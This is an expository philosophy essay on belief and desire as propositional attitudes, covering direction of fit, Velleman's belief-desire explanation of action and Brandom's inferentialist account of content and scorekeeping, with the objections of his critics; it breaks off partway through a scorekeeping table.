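# Belief and desire as propositional attitudes: Brandom, Platts, Smith and Velleman

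## Content, attitude and the explanation of action

A propositional attitude is a mental state, such as believing, hoping or wanting, that has a proposition as its object. A proposition is what someone states by uttering a complete declarative sentence, and it can be true or false. Philosophers call the proposition the content of the attitude. When Galileo believed that the earth moves, his attitude was belief and its content was that the earth moves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell often gets the credit for the term, and he and the German logician Gottlob Frege did the most to make the subject central in analytic philosophy.

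Much of the interest of belief and desire comes from their use in explaining action. People work out why someone did what he did, or what he will do next, from what he believes and what he wants. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at the party, anyone who knows this will expect him to stay at home. The explanation needs both a state that concerns how things are and a state that concerns how Jay would like them to be.

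Philosophers disagree about what belief and desire are. Robert Brandom replaces belief with a kind of commitment, whose content depends on what follows from it, what it follows from and what it rules out. Mark Platts, Michael Smith and David Velleman each developed a version of the view that a desire is a distinctive attitude towards a proposition.

### One proposition, several attitudes

Philosophers use propositions in several roles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines them by two: they are the sharable objects of the attitudes and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. A particular episode of thinking in one person's head cannot be a proposition, because propositions are sharable. Propositions also cannot be facts or events, since they can be false and there are no false facts. They differ from sentences too, because Galileo would have said "La terra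 si muove" to state the same proposition that an English speaker states by saying that the earth moves.

Ordinary reasoning seems to rely on propositions that different people can say or believe. Suppose Charles believes everything Thomas said, and Thomas said that cats purr. It follows that Charles believes that cats purr. The simplest explanation is that Thomas said and Charles believes the same thing, the proposition that cats purr.

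One proposition can also be the object of quite different attitudes in the same person. Imagine a volunteer in a sleep experiment who has to live for a week without clocks, and take the proposition that she would express with the words "I know the time". If she has just heard a church bell strike four, she may believe it. If she is bored and disoriented, she may want it to be true. And if she cares about the experiment and has caught sight of a technician's wristwatch, she may fear that it is true, because her data will then be worthless. Her attitude differs from case to case, while the content is the same throughout. (The example has to stay with one person. In someone else's mouth the words "I know the time" express a different proposition, about someone else.)

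Philosophers usually sort the attitudes into two families. Believing, suspecting and expecting are cognitive, or belief-like; desiring, wishing and hoping are conative, or desire-like. Fear doesn't fit neatly into either family. The volunteer who fears that she knows the time thinks it at least possible that she does, which is cognitive, and is also set against it, which is conative. So the cognitive and the conative may be better understood as elements that an attitude can contain than as categories into which every attitude must fit.

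Some philosophers doubt that propositions exist. Frege held that they are abstract objects, outside space and outside any individual mind, and it is hard to see how a thinker could grasp such a thing. Russell, who had helped to develop the theory, declared in 1918 that "obviously propositions are nothing". A sceptic can also resist the argument from shared objects, or at least a looser version of it. Two red things have something in common, since both are red, but it does not follow that both are related to a further entity, redness. Perhaps two believers who agree have something in common only in that way. The explanation of action does not depend on settling this dispute. It requires that a belief and a desire can match in content, which both Frege and his critics want to allow.

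### How a belief and a desire combine

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, sets out the standard story with an example that he borrows from Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who did most to make the causal view of action the dominant one. A man wants to know the time. He believes that looking at his watch will result in his knowing the time. So he looks at his watch. In terms of attitudes and contents, the story has three states:

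- a desire, with the content "I know the time";
- a belief, with the content "Looking at my watch will result in my knowing the time";
- a new desire, with the content "I look at my watch", which the first two states combine to cause.

The chain can stop there because the man can simply look at his watch if he wants to. If he had wanted to know the time in Lima, the new desire might have been to find out the time difference, and he would have needed a further belief about how to do that.

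The man's desire to know the time and his belief that looking at his watch will result in his knowing it combine only because their contents overlap. What he wants, that he knows the time, is also part of what he believes. The other part of the belief, looking at his watch, becomes the content of a new desire. In general, someone who wants *p* and believes that doing *q* will result in *p* comes to want to do *q*. If the man wants to know the time but believes only that his watch will show him the date, his desire and belief give him no motive to look. This need for overlap is a strong reason for treating desire as a propositional attitude. If the object of desire were of a wholly different kind from the object of belief, it would be puzzling how the two states could combine.

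Overlap between the contents of a belief and a desire is not enough to explain an action, however. Velleman points out that the two contents by themselves favour neither looking at the watch nor ignoring it. Someone with the same belief about his watch but an aversion to knowing the time would avoid looking at it, as the volunteer in the sleep experiment would. The explanation also fails if the attitudes are swapped. A man who *believes* that he knows the time and *wants* it to be true that looking at his watch would tell him may have a reason to get the watch repaired, but these states do not explain why he would glance at it. An explanation of action must therefore specify both the contents of the agent's states and his attitude towards each content.

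A person may not act on a desire because another desire is stronger. A thirsty man who knows that there is a drink in the fridge may stay on the couch, and if nothing physical prevents him from getting up, the likely explanation is that he wants something else more. Belief-desire explanations therefore depend on the strength of desires as well as their content. The watch example leaves this out because the man in it has only one desire.

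The other complication concerns the word "because", which Velleman reads causally: the desire and the belief bring about the action. Under the influence of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe, many philosophers in the first half of the twentieth century denied that reasons are causes. They held that citing a man's desire makes sense of what he did, or justifies it, without naming a cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal view became dominant largely through Davidson. The watch example supports that view. A host may want to know the time and also want to hint to a guest that it is late. Either desire would make sense of his looking at his watch. If he looked only because of the first, something must make that desire the real explanation, and the obvious candidate is that it caused the movement and the second did not.

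### The shopper and the detective

If belief and desire can share a content, some further difference must separate them. This difference is usually called direction of fit: beliefs are meant to match the world, whereas the world is meant to match desires. The standard illustration comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* reproduces in full. A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has "butter" on it and the man comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing the word on the list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct the word.

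The American philosopher John Searle retold the story in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975). In his version, the shopper and the detective leave the supermarket with identical lists of beans, butter, bacon and bread. The lists differ only in what they are for, and the difference shows when a list and the purchases disagree. Searle was classifying speech acts, the things people do in speaking, such as stating, ordering and promising. He separated the propositional content of an utterance from its force, which determines how that content is supposed to relate to the world. Statements and descriptions, like the detective's list, have a word-to-world direction of fit, while requests, commands and promises, like the shopper's list, have a world-to-word direction. He also noted that a person who makes a statement expresses a belief and a person who gives an order expresses a desire, which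 makes it easy to apply the contrast to the mental states themselves.

Velleman describes belief as grasping a proposition as patterned after the world, and desire as grasping it as a pattern for the world to follow. A man who believes that he knows the time regards that proposition as true, while a man who wants to know the time regards it as something to be made true. The words "as true" and "as to be made true" describe how a person holds the content and add nothing to it. Velleman does not mean that the believer has a second thought, "it is true that I know the time", since that thought would need its own attitude, and so on without end.

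When a belief and a desire have the same content, the belief's truth condition is also the desire's satisfaction condition, which is what has to be the case for the desire to be fulfilled. For example, the volunteer's belief that she knows the time is true in exactly the circumstances in which her desire to know the time is satisfied. These conditions therefore don't distinguish the two states. The states differ in what ought to happen, or tends to happen, when the condition is not met.

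Anscombe was not drawing this distinction. Her passage concerns intentions, orders and records, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it contains nothing about belief or desire as mental states. On that reading, the lists illustrate two ways of knowing what happens, by recording it correctly and by doing it on purpose. Frost (2012) argues similarly, in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, that she was comparing a kind of mental state, belief, with a kind of event, action.

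Anscombe's example is clear because the mistake in it has a definite location, but replacing intention with desire removes this feature. Somebody has made a mistake when a shopper comes home with the wrong thing, but not when a man wants sunshine and it rains. Platts seems to have noticed the difficulty. In a passage that Frost quotes, he writes that false beliefs should be discarded, but he adds the qualifier "crudely" when he says that the world should be changed to fit our desires. Frost argues that there is no moral sense in which the world should be changed to fit someone's desire to commit murder out of mere curiosity. Frost concludes from this and other asymmetries that direction of fit is a hopeless idea.

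The objection to direction of fit counts against the claim that belief and desire are mirror images, with one relation running in opposite directions, but some uses of the idea don't depend on that claim. It is still true that someone who learns that *p* is false thereby has reason to stop believing *p*, but not to stop wanting it. This observation describes the difference between belief and desire without explaining it. Smith offers an explanation in terms of what beliefs and desires dispose a person to do, and Velleman argues that direction of fit alone cannot distinguish belief from imagining, or desire from wishing.

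### Two questions about every attitude

The example of the man with the watch raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what gives his state its propositional content, so that it is about his knowing the time rather than the date. The second is what makes that state a desire rather than a belief with the same content.

One question about attitudes is what relates a person to one proposition rather than another. A second is what distinguishes believing from wanting. An answer to one need not include an answer to the other. Frege and Russell's classical view, on which an attitude is a relation between a person and a proposition, does not by itself answer either. The main theories of desire mostly concern the second question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists several of them, each in the form "for an organism to desire *p* is for ...". On an action-based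 theory, the organism is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring about *p*. On a pleasure-based theory, it is disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that *p*, and displeasure in its seeming that not-*p*. On the simplest good-based theory, it believes that *p* is good. Since *p* appears on both sides of each account, each theorist assumes that the organism can already have states with the content *p*, and asks what more it takes for one of those states to be a desire.

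On the simplest form of dispositionalism, popular when behaviourism dominated psychology, to believe that it is raining just is to be disposed to behave in certain observable ways. The same dispositions would then have to settle both what the state is about and that it is a belief. This is difficult because a disposition to look at one's wrist, as when checking a watch, depends on a desire and a belief together. A different pair could produce the same movement, so the disposition cannot be matched to any one desire or belief.

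Brandom starts from the first question and answers it with inferentialism, the view that a claim's content is fixed by its role in inference, and not first by what it refers to. Platts, Smith and Velleman, in their work on desire, mainly address the second. They defend or refine forms of the attitude-based view, on which a state is a desire because of the attitude it involves toward a proposition, and not because of a feeling or a special content. The two projects are compatible up to a point. But a theory that explains content through inference applies most naturally to claims, which people assert, challenge and defend. A desire is not a claim, so an inferentialist who accepts the story of the watch has to explain how the desire gets a content that fits so exactly into the belief.

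## How inference gives a claim its content

Brandom set out his theory of content in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and gave a shorter version in *Articulating Reasons* (2000). The theory applies first to claims. He starts from the distinction people draw in practice between good and bad inferences, and he explains truth as what the good ones preserve. Most philosophers who explain the content of a claim work in the opposite direction. They begin with what words stand for. A name picks out an object, a predicate picks out a property, and together they determine when a sentence is true. A good inference is then one that never leads from a truth to a falsehood. Brandom also explains what a person asserts by what she does in asserting it, an approach he calls pragmatism. He treats the whole claim as the basic unit of content because a name on its own cannot be a premise or a conclusion.

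### What the parrot lacks

Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red!" whenever it sees something red. The bird may be as reliable as any human observer, but reliable responses are common. As Brandom points out in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, iron rusts in wet surroundings but not dry ones, and a motion detector turns on the porch light for large moving things but not small ones. In a sense the iron sorts its surroundings into wet and dry, yet nobody would say it has the concept of wetness.

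A person who says "That's red" commits herself to the thing's being red, and therefore coloured, and she cannot properly add that it is green all over. If challenged, she owes a reason, perhaps that the thing is scarlet. She can also use her claim as a reason for another one. A parrot's squawk of "That's red" neither supports another claim nor needs support. For Brandom, having the concept *red* is a practical ability to tell what follows from calling something red, what would count as evidence for it and what it excludes.

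Brandom imagines people who treat a certain noise as the correct response to red things. This shared norm does not give them the concept of red until they also treat the noise as a reason for other moves and as something that may need a reason itself. So on his view nobody can have only one concept, because the content of each lies in its relations to others. Jerry Fodor, one of Brandom's main critics, thought that a creature could in principle have exactly one, as MacFarlane notes in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism* (2009).

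The parrot example is good evidence that responding reliably is not enough for having a concept, but it is no evidence that inference is enough or comes first in the explanation. Brandom himself thinks that someone who could never respond to red things would lack an essential part of the concept of red.

### Inferences without a hidden premise

Someone who learns that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton can infer that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. The inference is good because of the concepts *west* and *east*, not its logical form, since replacing only "west" with "north" would make it bad. Brandom follows the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in calling such inferences material. Another of Sellars's examples is the inference from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon".

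Many philosophers would say that the speaker has left out a premise. Adding "If one place is to the west of another, the other is to the east of it" makes the argument valid by its form. Brandom thinks this only replaces the goodness of an inference with the truth of a conditional. The reasoner must still be able to infer the conclusion from the enlarged set of premises. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that insisting on writing this ability down as a premise leads to an infinite regress, because each new argument needs another premise of the same kind. Besides, the only evidence that speakers rely on the hidden premise is that they treat the original inference as good. A child may use "east" and "west" correctly before she can do much with "if", and it would be odd to credit her with a tacit grasp of logic to explain this.

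Brandom then defines formal goodness in terms of material goodness. An inference is good in virtue of its logical form if it is materially good and stays so however one replaces its non-logical words. He also gives conditionals the new role of stating inferences that speakers already accept. Someone who calls Leo a lion is already committed to Leo's being a mammal. When she says "If Leo is a lion, then Leo is a mammal", she turns an inference she was prepared to make into a claim that other people can question. The title *Making It Explicit* refers to this.

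Carroll's regress proves that a reasoner needs some rules that are not premises, but it does not settle the dispute, because a defender of the hidden premise can answer that purely logical rules are enough. The point about evidence is stronger: if a speaker behaves the same way with or without the hidden premise, attributing it to her explains nothing more about her behavior.

### Circumstances and consequences of application

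The German logician Gerhard Gentzen defined each logical word by two kinds of rule. For "and", an introduction rule allows someone to infer "*A* and *B*" from *A* together with *B*, and an elimination rule allows her to infer either part from "*A* and *B*". Michael Dummett, a British philosopher, extended this pattern to words in general. A word has circumstances of application, in which its use is correct, and consequences of application, which follow from its use. In Brandom's version, anyone who uses a word endorses the inference from its circumstances to its consequences.

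Dummett's example is "Boche", a First World War slur for Germans. The circumstance for applying it to a man is that he is German, and the consequence is that he is barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans. Anyone who uses the word accepts the step from "German" to "cruel", even if he would never say that all Germans are cruel. A person who rejects that step cannot just deny that Hans, a German, is a Boche, because the rules for the word make him one. She has to refuse to use the word. She can also state the inference as a conditional, "If a man is German, he is cruel", and openly challenge it.

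"German" and "Boche" have the same circumstances of application but differ in content, so an account of content must cover more than the conditions in which people apply a word, as the parrot example also showed. But a critic of the slur understands it without being at all inclined to draw the inference. On Brandom's account, understanding a word must therefore consist in knowing what its users are committed to, which doesn't require being willing to share that commitment.

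Scientific words also link circumstances to consequences. Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, says that using the concept *temperature* means endorsing every inference from any of its proper circumstances to any of its proper consequences. "Boche" is faulty because the inference it licenses is bad, which people discover by learning about Germans.

"Red" is harder to fit into the pattern, because people usually apply it on looking at something and not as the conclusion of an inference. Brandom deals with this by distinguishing three strengths of inferentialism:

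- Weak inferentialism holds that a sentence would mean something different if none of the inferences it takes part in were as they are. Hardly anyone denies this.
- Hyperinferentialism holds that inferences between sentences are sufficient for content. Brandom accepts it for logical words and thinks it hopeless for "red".
- Strong inferentialism, his own view, holds that inferences are sufficient if one also counts material inferences, incompatibilities, and the link between circumstances and consequences that are not themselves claims.

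Brandom illustrates the last of these links with a culture in which white is the colour of death and people shun whatever is associated with death, so they avoid white things when they see them. Neither the seeing nor the avoiding is a claim, but by using their word for white they endorse moving from one to the other. Strong inferentialism owes much of its plausibility to this broad use of "inference". A critic may fairly say that the theory still relies on people's relations to the world and just calls them inferences. Brandom would reply that seeing white things contributes to the concept only because of what it entitles people to do or say next.

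### The three relations that fix content

Brandom builds the theory from two notions, commitment and entitlement. A speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment, which includes responsibility for defending the claim and for what follows from it. She has an entitlement to that commitment when it is justified. People in a conversation keep track of both by using three relations between claims.

An inference from *p* to *q* preserves commitment if anyone committed to *p* is thereby committed to *q*. Suppose all the yachts in the harbour are sloops, and a woman says the *John B.* is in the harbour. A listener who knows about the yachts will take her to be committed to the claim that it is a sloop, whether or not she realises it. Brandom regards commitment-preserving inference as a generalisation of deductive inference.

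An inference from *p* to *q* preserves entitlement if being entitled to *p* entitles one to *q*, other things being equal. Someone entitled to say that the sky is red at sunset has a reason to say that tomorrow will be fine. She isn't committed to saying it, since she may also know that the barometer is falling, which is a reason to expect a storm. Such inferences generalise inductive inference, and good ones can lead from true premises to conclusions that contradict each other.

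Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. If a man says that he will work in his office all day tomorrow and also that he will drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon, he is committed to both claims but entitled to neither.

Incompatibility yields a further kind of inference. A claim *p* incompatibility-entails *q* if everything incompatible with *q* is also incompatible with *p*. Writing I(*p*) for the set of claims incompatible with *p*, the condition is that I(*q*) is a subset of I(*p*). Take an animal called Cleo, and consider only three things that might be true of her: that she is a squid, that she is an octopus and that she is a reptile. Then

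- I(Cleo is a vertebrate) = {squid, octopus}
- I(Cleo is a mammal) = {squid, octopus, reptile}

"Cleo is a mammal" entails "Cleo is a vertebrate" because everything that rules out her being a vertebrate also rules out her being a mammal. The reverse entailment fails because being a reptile rules out being a mammal but not being a vertebrate.

Brandom argues that if *p* incompatibility-entails *q*, meaning that everything incompatible with *q* is also incompatible with *p*, then the inference from *p* to *q* preserves commitment. Being committed to a claim partly means being responsible for answering challenges to it, and people challenge a claim by asserting something incompatible with it. Every challenge to *q* is therefore also a challenge to *p*, so nobody can fully defend *p* without defending *q*. Brandom argues similarly that inferences that preserve commitment also preserve entitlement,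 and he concludes that the three kinds of inference are strictly ordered in strength.

Brandom's definitions do not quite separate preserving commitment from incompatibility entailment, even in the yacht example, which ought to illustrate the difference because the yachts in the harbour merely happen to be sloops. Anyone committed to the *John B.*'s being in the harbour is, for this listener, committed to its being a sloop, and so cannot be entitled to say that it is a ketch, which has two masts where a sloop has one. By definition, then, being in the harbour is incompatible with being a ketch, and the accidental inference becomes an incompatibility entailment. To prevent this, Brandom has to count claims as incompatible only if they would exclude each other whatever happened to be moored there. Commitment and entitlement do not supply that restriction by themselves, though he does say that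 incompatibility entailments hold in counterfactual cases: if a pet octopus were a mammal, she would be a vertebrate.

All these relations concern what people ought to accept, so people can still hold conflicting beliefs. Brandom describes a microbiologist who infers from a patient's symptoms that the bacteria in a sample are *E. coli*, which is Gram-negative. She then stains the sample and sees it turn purple, which indicates a Gram-positive species. She has two incompatible commitments and is entitled to neither, though the theory does not determine which she should give up. A philosopher who identifies a belief with what it causes has more trouble explaining such conflicts, because one person would have to be in states that cause incompatible behaviour.

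### What the later formal work changes

Incompatibility entailment doesn't fit much of everyday reasoning. Such entailments always chain together, because a subset of a subset is a subset. And if extra premises can only add to what a set of claims excludes, learning more never makes an entailment fail. But the inference from a red sky to fine weather fails when the barometer falls. Everyday inferences don't always chain together either. "Pip is a penguin" supports "Pip is a bird", and "Pip is a bird" supports "Pip can fly", but "Pip is a penguin" doesn't support "Pip can fly".

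In *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), Ulf Hlobil and Brandom drop the requirements that good implications survive added premises and that they chain together. They still hold that sentences have content through their relations to other sentences, and they ask, as Brandom puts it in *Articulating the Structure of Reasons* (2025), what sort of logic and semantics such contents allow. The basic acts are now asserting and denying, which express the attitudes of accepting and rejecting. The idea that some combinations of accepting and rejecting are incoherent covers both implication and incompatibility. Premises imply a conclusion if it is incoherent to accept them all and reject the conclusion, a formulation that the introductory essay *taking nonlogical concepts seriously* also uses. Claims are incompatible if it is incoherent to accept them all.

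The content of a sentence *A* becomes a pair of roles, ⟨a⁺, a⁻⟩. a⁺ records which implications are good when *A* is among the premises, and a⁻ records which are good when *A* is among the conclusions. The lecture handout *Roles and Reasons* lists rules for deriving the roles of complex sentences from those of their parts. Negation swaps the two roles, so "not *A*" has the content ⟨a⁻, a⁺⟩. As a premise, "*A* and *B*" has the same effect as *A* and *B* given as separate premises. "If *A* then *B*" follows from some premises exactly when *B* follows from those premises together with *A*, so a conditional still states an inference in the form of a claim.

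The main gain for Brandom's position is that defeasible material inferences become the general case, rather than a weaker form of strict inference. Strict inferences are those that still hold whatever premises are added. The rules do not determine the roles of simple sentences. A logician must supply these before calculating anything, for example by starting with the fact that a red sky is a reason to expect fine weather.

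### Whether the rejected view is a straw man

In *Motivating inferentialism*, John McDowell doubts that Brandom has given good reasons for wanting an inferentialist theory. Brandom recommends inferentialism by contrasting it with a representational view whose faults are obvious, and McDowell suspects that this view is a straw man. If it is, its faults give us little reason to accept inferentialism.

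McDowell also thinks Brandom misreads the early Frege. In 1879 Frege wrote that "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" and its passive counterpart have the same conceptual content, because the same conclusions follow from each when combined with the same further premises. Brandom takes this as a statement of inferentialism. But we can test whether two sentences have the same content by comparing their inferential roles, even if content doesn't consist in inferential role. Fodor and Lepore make the same point about Frege in *Brandom's Burdens* (2001).

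Brandom replies, in effect, that he does not object to representation as such. He rejects the reductive inferentialist claim that states could first stand in inferential relations and only later come to represent anything: "There is no inference without reference." He holds that one can state, in purely inferential terms, conditions under which an expression has both an inferential role and a reference. He had already said in *Making It Explicit* that his criticisms of representationalism were not arguments against treating representation as a central notion.

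This answers the charge by giving up the argument that McDowell attacked, so inferentialism needs other support. Brandom's best candidate is Sellars's argument that to grasp even a concept like *horse*, a person must distinguish what would follow from something's being a horse in other circumstances from what merely happens to be true of horses here. Fodor and Fred Dretske rely on laws and counterfactuals to explain the content of "horse" by its reliable connection with horses, but neither explains the content of words like "would" or "must" in the same way. A representationalist may yet fill this gap, and McDowell is right that motivation matters a good deal for a theory that is still largely a programme.

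### Which inferences count

Fodor and Lepore ask the more basic question of which inferences give a claim its content. Purely logical inferences are too few, since they do not distinguish "That's a cat" from "That's a mat". Inferences that are good because of meaning would be enough, but they depend on meaning and so cannot explain it. If every material inference counts, grasping a concept requires knowing everything relevant about the world, and only God has any concepts. They find the thunder example especially bad because thunder follows lightning by the laws of meteorology, not by a rule of language.

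Brandom describes two possible answers to the question of which inferences belong to a concept. One is Sellars's, who would count the inferences that hold in counterfactual cases. If the coin in someone's pocket were copper, it would melt at 1083.4°C, so the inference from being copper to melting at that temperature belongs to the concept *copper*. The inference from being in the pocket to being copper does not, because a nickel put there would not turn into copper. Brandom admits that on this view scientists who correct a law of nature also change their concepts. Fodor and Lepore (2007), in *Brandom Beleaguered*, think this is absurd, because whoever discovered the specific gravity of water discovered something about water and did not start talking about something else. They add that a train timetable supports the counterfactual that a punctual train would have arrived by now, but the timetable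 is not part of the concept of a train or of anything else.

In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom adopts W. V. Quine's answer that all of a claim's inferences count towards its content and none of them hold by meaning alone. This avoids having to sort the inferences that count from those that don't. But it also makes what follows from a claim depend on everything else one accepts, so it is as hard as possible to explain how people with different beliefs can share the same content.

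Fodor and Lepore also observe that the belief that it will rain and the hope that it will rain have the same content, yet play very different parts in a person's reasoning. If content were the role of the *state*, the two would differ in content. Brandom can answer that the role belongs to the claim that it will rain, and that the hope gets its content from that claim. This answer lets the belief and the hope share their content, but it makes hopes and desires depend on assertion for what they are about.

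### Whether two people can share a content

Ernest Rutherford believed many things about electrons that physicists now reject. If the content of "Electrons orbit the nucleus" depends on everything the speaker accepts, a modern physicist who denies the sentence is not denying what Rutherford said. Communication and scientific progress then seem impossible. Whiting, in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, observes that supporters and critics of inferential theories usually agree that the solution is to separate the inferences that determine meaning from the rest. Brandom rejects that separation, so he needs a different solution.

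Brandom says that Rutherford and a modern physicist can both be talking about electrons even if they say different things about them. This helps only if he can explain reference in inferential terms, which he attempts through an account of how people report each other's beliefs.

Brandom also rejects the view that communication copies an idea from one head to another. Suppose a hunter says "That animal is a deer" and his companion can see that it is a horse. She understands him if she can work out what follows from the remark for him and what follows for her. He has reason, from his point of view, to shoot at the animal if he wants to shoot a deer, while she can infer that he would probably be shooting a horse. Brandom compares them to Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers, who perform one dance while doing different steps.

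Brandom's most ambitious reply is that a concept is a norm that binds people whether or not they know all that it requires. A person who calls a coin copper says something that is true only if the coin will melt at 1084°C, even if she has never heard of melting points. The same standard applies to two speakers with different opinions about copper, so they share the concept. Fodor and Lepore object that speakers who disagree about whether "dog" implies "animal" accept different norms. But his standard depends on which inferences are correct, not on which ones either speaker accepts.

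I think the reply secures a shared content, provided that there are facts about which inferences are correct, but it is the wrong content for predicting what people do. The hunter raises his gun because of what he takes to follow from "That animal is a deer", and what really follows doesn't matter until he fires. Brandom marks this difference by distinguishing a person's conception from the concept she applies. To explain an action we need the conception, and conceptions vary from person to person, as his critics said. Partial overlap between conceptions may be enough, since the companion can predict the shot without sharing all of the hunter's opinions about deer.

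### Whether inferential roles compose

People understand sentences that nobody has uttered before. The standard explanation is that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they fit together. Fodor and Lepore argue that inferential roles do not combine in this way. Brandom gives a good example of this problem for his own view. We cannot infer that an apple is red from its being ripe alone, or from its being a Macintosh alone, but we can infer it from both together. No one could work this out from the separate roles of "ripe" and "Macintosh".

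Brandom accepts the example but denies that it shows a defect. He says that languages are less compositional than his critics suppose, and that sometimes one has to look at the apples. For the rest, he relies on substitution. Two words play the same role if replacing one with the other never turns a good inference into a bad one. A theorist can start with the inferences among a limited stock of familiar sentences, use substitution to work out what each word contributes, and then recombine the words into new sentences. Brandom compares this theorist to a chemist who explains the behaviour of gases by molecules and only later explains the molecules by atoms.

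Fodor and Lepore also dispute Brandom's claim that inferences made by substituting one name for another are reversible, unlike those made by substituting predicates, where "red" implies "coloured" but not the reverse. They point out that "Father was at Magdalen" implies "Father was at Oxford", but not the other way round. Brandom answers that a real exception would have to run the same way in every sentence, and this one does not. "Peter has never set foot in Magdalen" implies nothing about whether he has set foot in Oxford.

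The answer is fair but limited. McCullagh goes further in *Do inferential roles compose?*, arguing that the facts Fodor and Lepore cite follow from an inferential theory that meets even their strong requirement of compositionality. Fodor and Lepore think that Brandom has confused how an interpreter discovers what words mean with what makes sentences mean what they do. A translator may begin with whole sentences, but the meaning of "Trees pollute the atmosphere" still depends on the meaning of "tree". Nor can one recover word meanings from sentence meanings, because a sentence's meaning can be divided among its words in many ways. "John loves Mary" means the same if "John" names Mary, "Mary" names John and "loves" means *is loved by*.

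That last example is a problem for anyone who works from one sentence at a time. Brandom works from many sentences and the inferences among them, which rule out many odd assignments, though perhaps not every systematic one. The rules in Hlobil and Brandom's book help with part of the problem by computing the roles of sentences built with "not", "and" and "if". But they do not compute the role of "This is a ripe Macintosh" from its words, and that part of the dispute remains open.

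### Whether pragmatism leads to inferentialism

Brandom often writes as if anyone who explains meaning by use should become an inferentialist, because inferring, unlike representing, is something people do. MacFarlane denies that this follows. Davidson thought that a theory of meaning should be judged only by how people speak and act, yet he built his own theory on truth conditions. Asserting is also something people do, and truth is in some sense a standard for it, so truth conditions are linked to practice as directly as inferential roles are.

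Listeners use Brandom's three relations to update their record of what a speaker is committed and entitled to. MacFarlane adds that the relations are not rules for inferring. If *p* commits a person to *q* and *q* turns out to be absurd, she may do better to give up *p* than to infer *q*. Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher, had made the same point about logic. Brandom's system also does not record the grounds on which anyone makes a claim. When someone challenges Tom's statement that an apple is ripe, he can defend it by saying that the apple is a Winesap and that it is red, even if he never inferred that it was ripe from either fact.

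In *Reasoning and Representing*, Brandom (2025) now adopts Harman's distinction between implication and the practice of inferring. This makes inferentialism clearer, but its defenders can no longer argue for it on the grounds that inferring is a kind of doing. They have to argue from what the theory can explain. Brandom made a testable claim of this kind when he said that outsiders could interpret and talk to any community whose practices had the right structure of commitments and entitlements.

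Pragmatism might still favour Brandom over Davidson in one respect. Davidson treats truth as a notion that nobody can define in terms of practice. If Brandom could define commitment and entitlement in purely practical terms, his theory would satisfy a stricter pragmatism than Davidson's does. MacFarlane thinks such definitions are hard to give. A commitment to the claim that frogs are amphibians is like a strike in baseball, an entry in a score that affects what players may do next. It is not an obligation to do any particular thing, and certainly not to assert all of the claim's endless consequences. Brandom proposes to explain the entry by the attitude of the person who records it, and the attitude by her readiness to impose sanctions. But the sanctions fall on people who have commitments without being entitled to them, so the explanation still uses the notion of being entitled to a commitment.

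## Belief as a commitment that others keep track of

Brandom replaces belief with doxastic commitment, the kind of commitment that an assertion expresses. Other people may hold a person to that commitment, ask her to defend it, and object if she says something that conflicts with it. Such a commitment is often compared to a debt. A man can owe ten pounds that he has forgotten about, and examining his state of mind would not settle whether he owes it.

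The idea comes from Kant. As Brandom reads him in *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Kant held that a judgment is the smallest thing a thinker can be responsible for, just as an action is the smallest thing an agent can be responsible for. Brandom therefore begins by asking what people do when they treat one another as having taken on commitments, rather than what state a believer's mind or brain is in.

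### What an assertion changes

Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing fabric in a room lit by a lamp. Ann picks up a swatch and says that it is red. She commits herself to its being red and to whatever follows from that. She also lends the claim her authority, so Ben may use it as a premise, for instance to conclude that the fabric will clash with a green carpet. But Ben can also attribute the commitment to Ann, treating her as bound by it, without undertaking it himself.

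Ben can rely on Ann's claim without her first proving it. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom says that speakers normally count as entitled to what they assert until someone gives a reason for doubt. If Ann had to justify every claim in advance, she would need further claims to do it, those would need justifying too, and she could never begin. The same reasoning limits challenges. In the simplest version of the model, Ben has to challenge Ann by asserting something incompatible with her claim, such as that the swatch is orange and only looks red under the lamp, and Ann can then ask him to defend that. Asking "How do you know?" over and over doesn't remove her entitlement.

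She can answer the challenge by giving a reason, perhaps that the label says "crimson", or by pointing out that she is a reliable judge of colours and can see the swatch well. She can also refer Ben to the shop assistant who told her, and the assistant then has to defend the claim.

Brandom describes two ways entitlement spreads. In justification, one person's entitlement passes from one claim to another, as when Ann moves from "red" to "coloured". In communication, entitlement to the same claim passes from one person to another. If Ben accepts a claim on Ann's word and a friend later challenges him, he can refer the friend to Ann. He loses his entitlement if she can't defend the claim, unless he has grounds of his own.

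### Ben's score

Brandom calls tracking these changes "scorekeeping", and he thinks that to understand a remark is to know how it changes the score. Ann and Ben each keep a score for both of them, and neither is the official scorer. The table follows Ben's score through a short conversation in which "green" means green all over.

| What happens | Ann, in Ben's score | Ben, in Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
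| Ann says, "The swatch is red." | Committed to "red" and "coloured", and entitled to both by default. Not entitled to "green". | No new commitments, but he may accept "red" on Ann's authority. |
| Ben accepts what she said. | No change. | Committed to "red" and "coloured", and entitled to both through Ann. Not entitled to "green". |
| Ben remembers how the swatch looked in daylight and says, "No, it's orange." | Still committed to "red" and "coloured". She must defend "red" to keep her entitlement to it. | Gives up "red". Committed to "orange" and "coloured", and entitled to both by default. |
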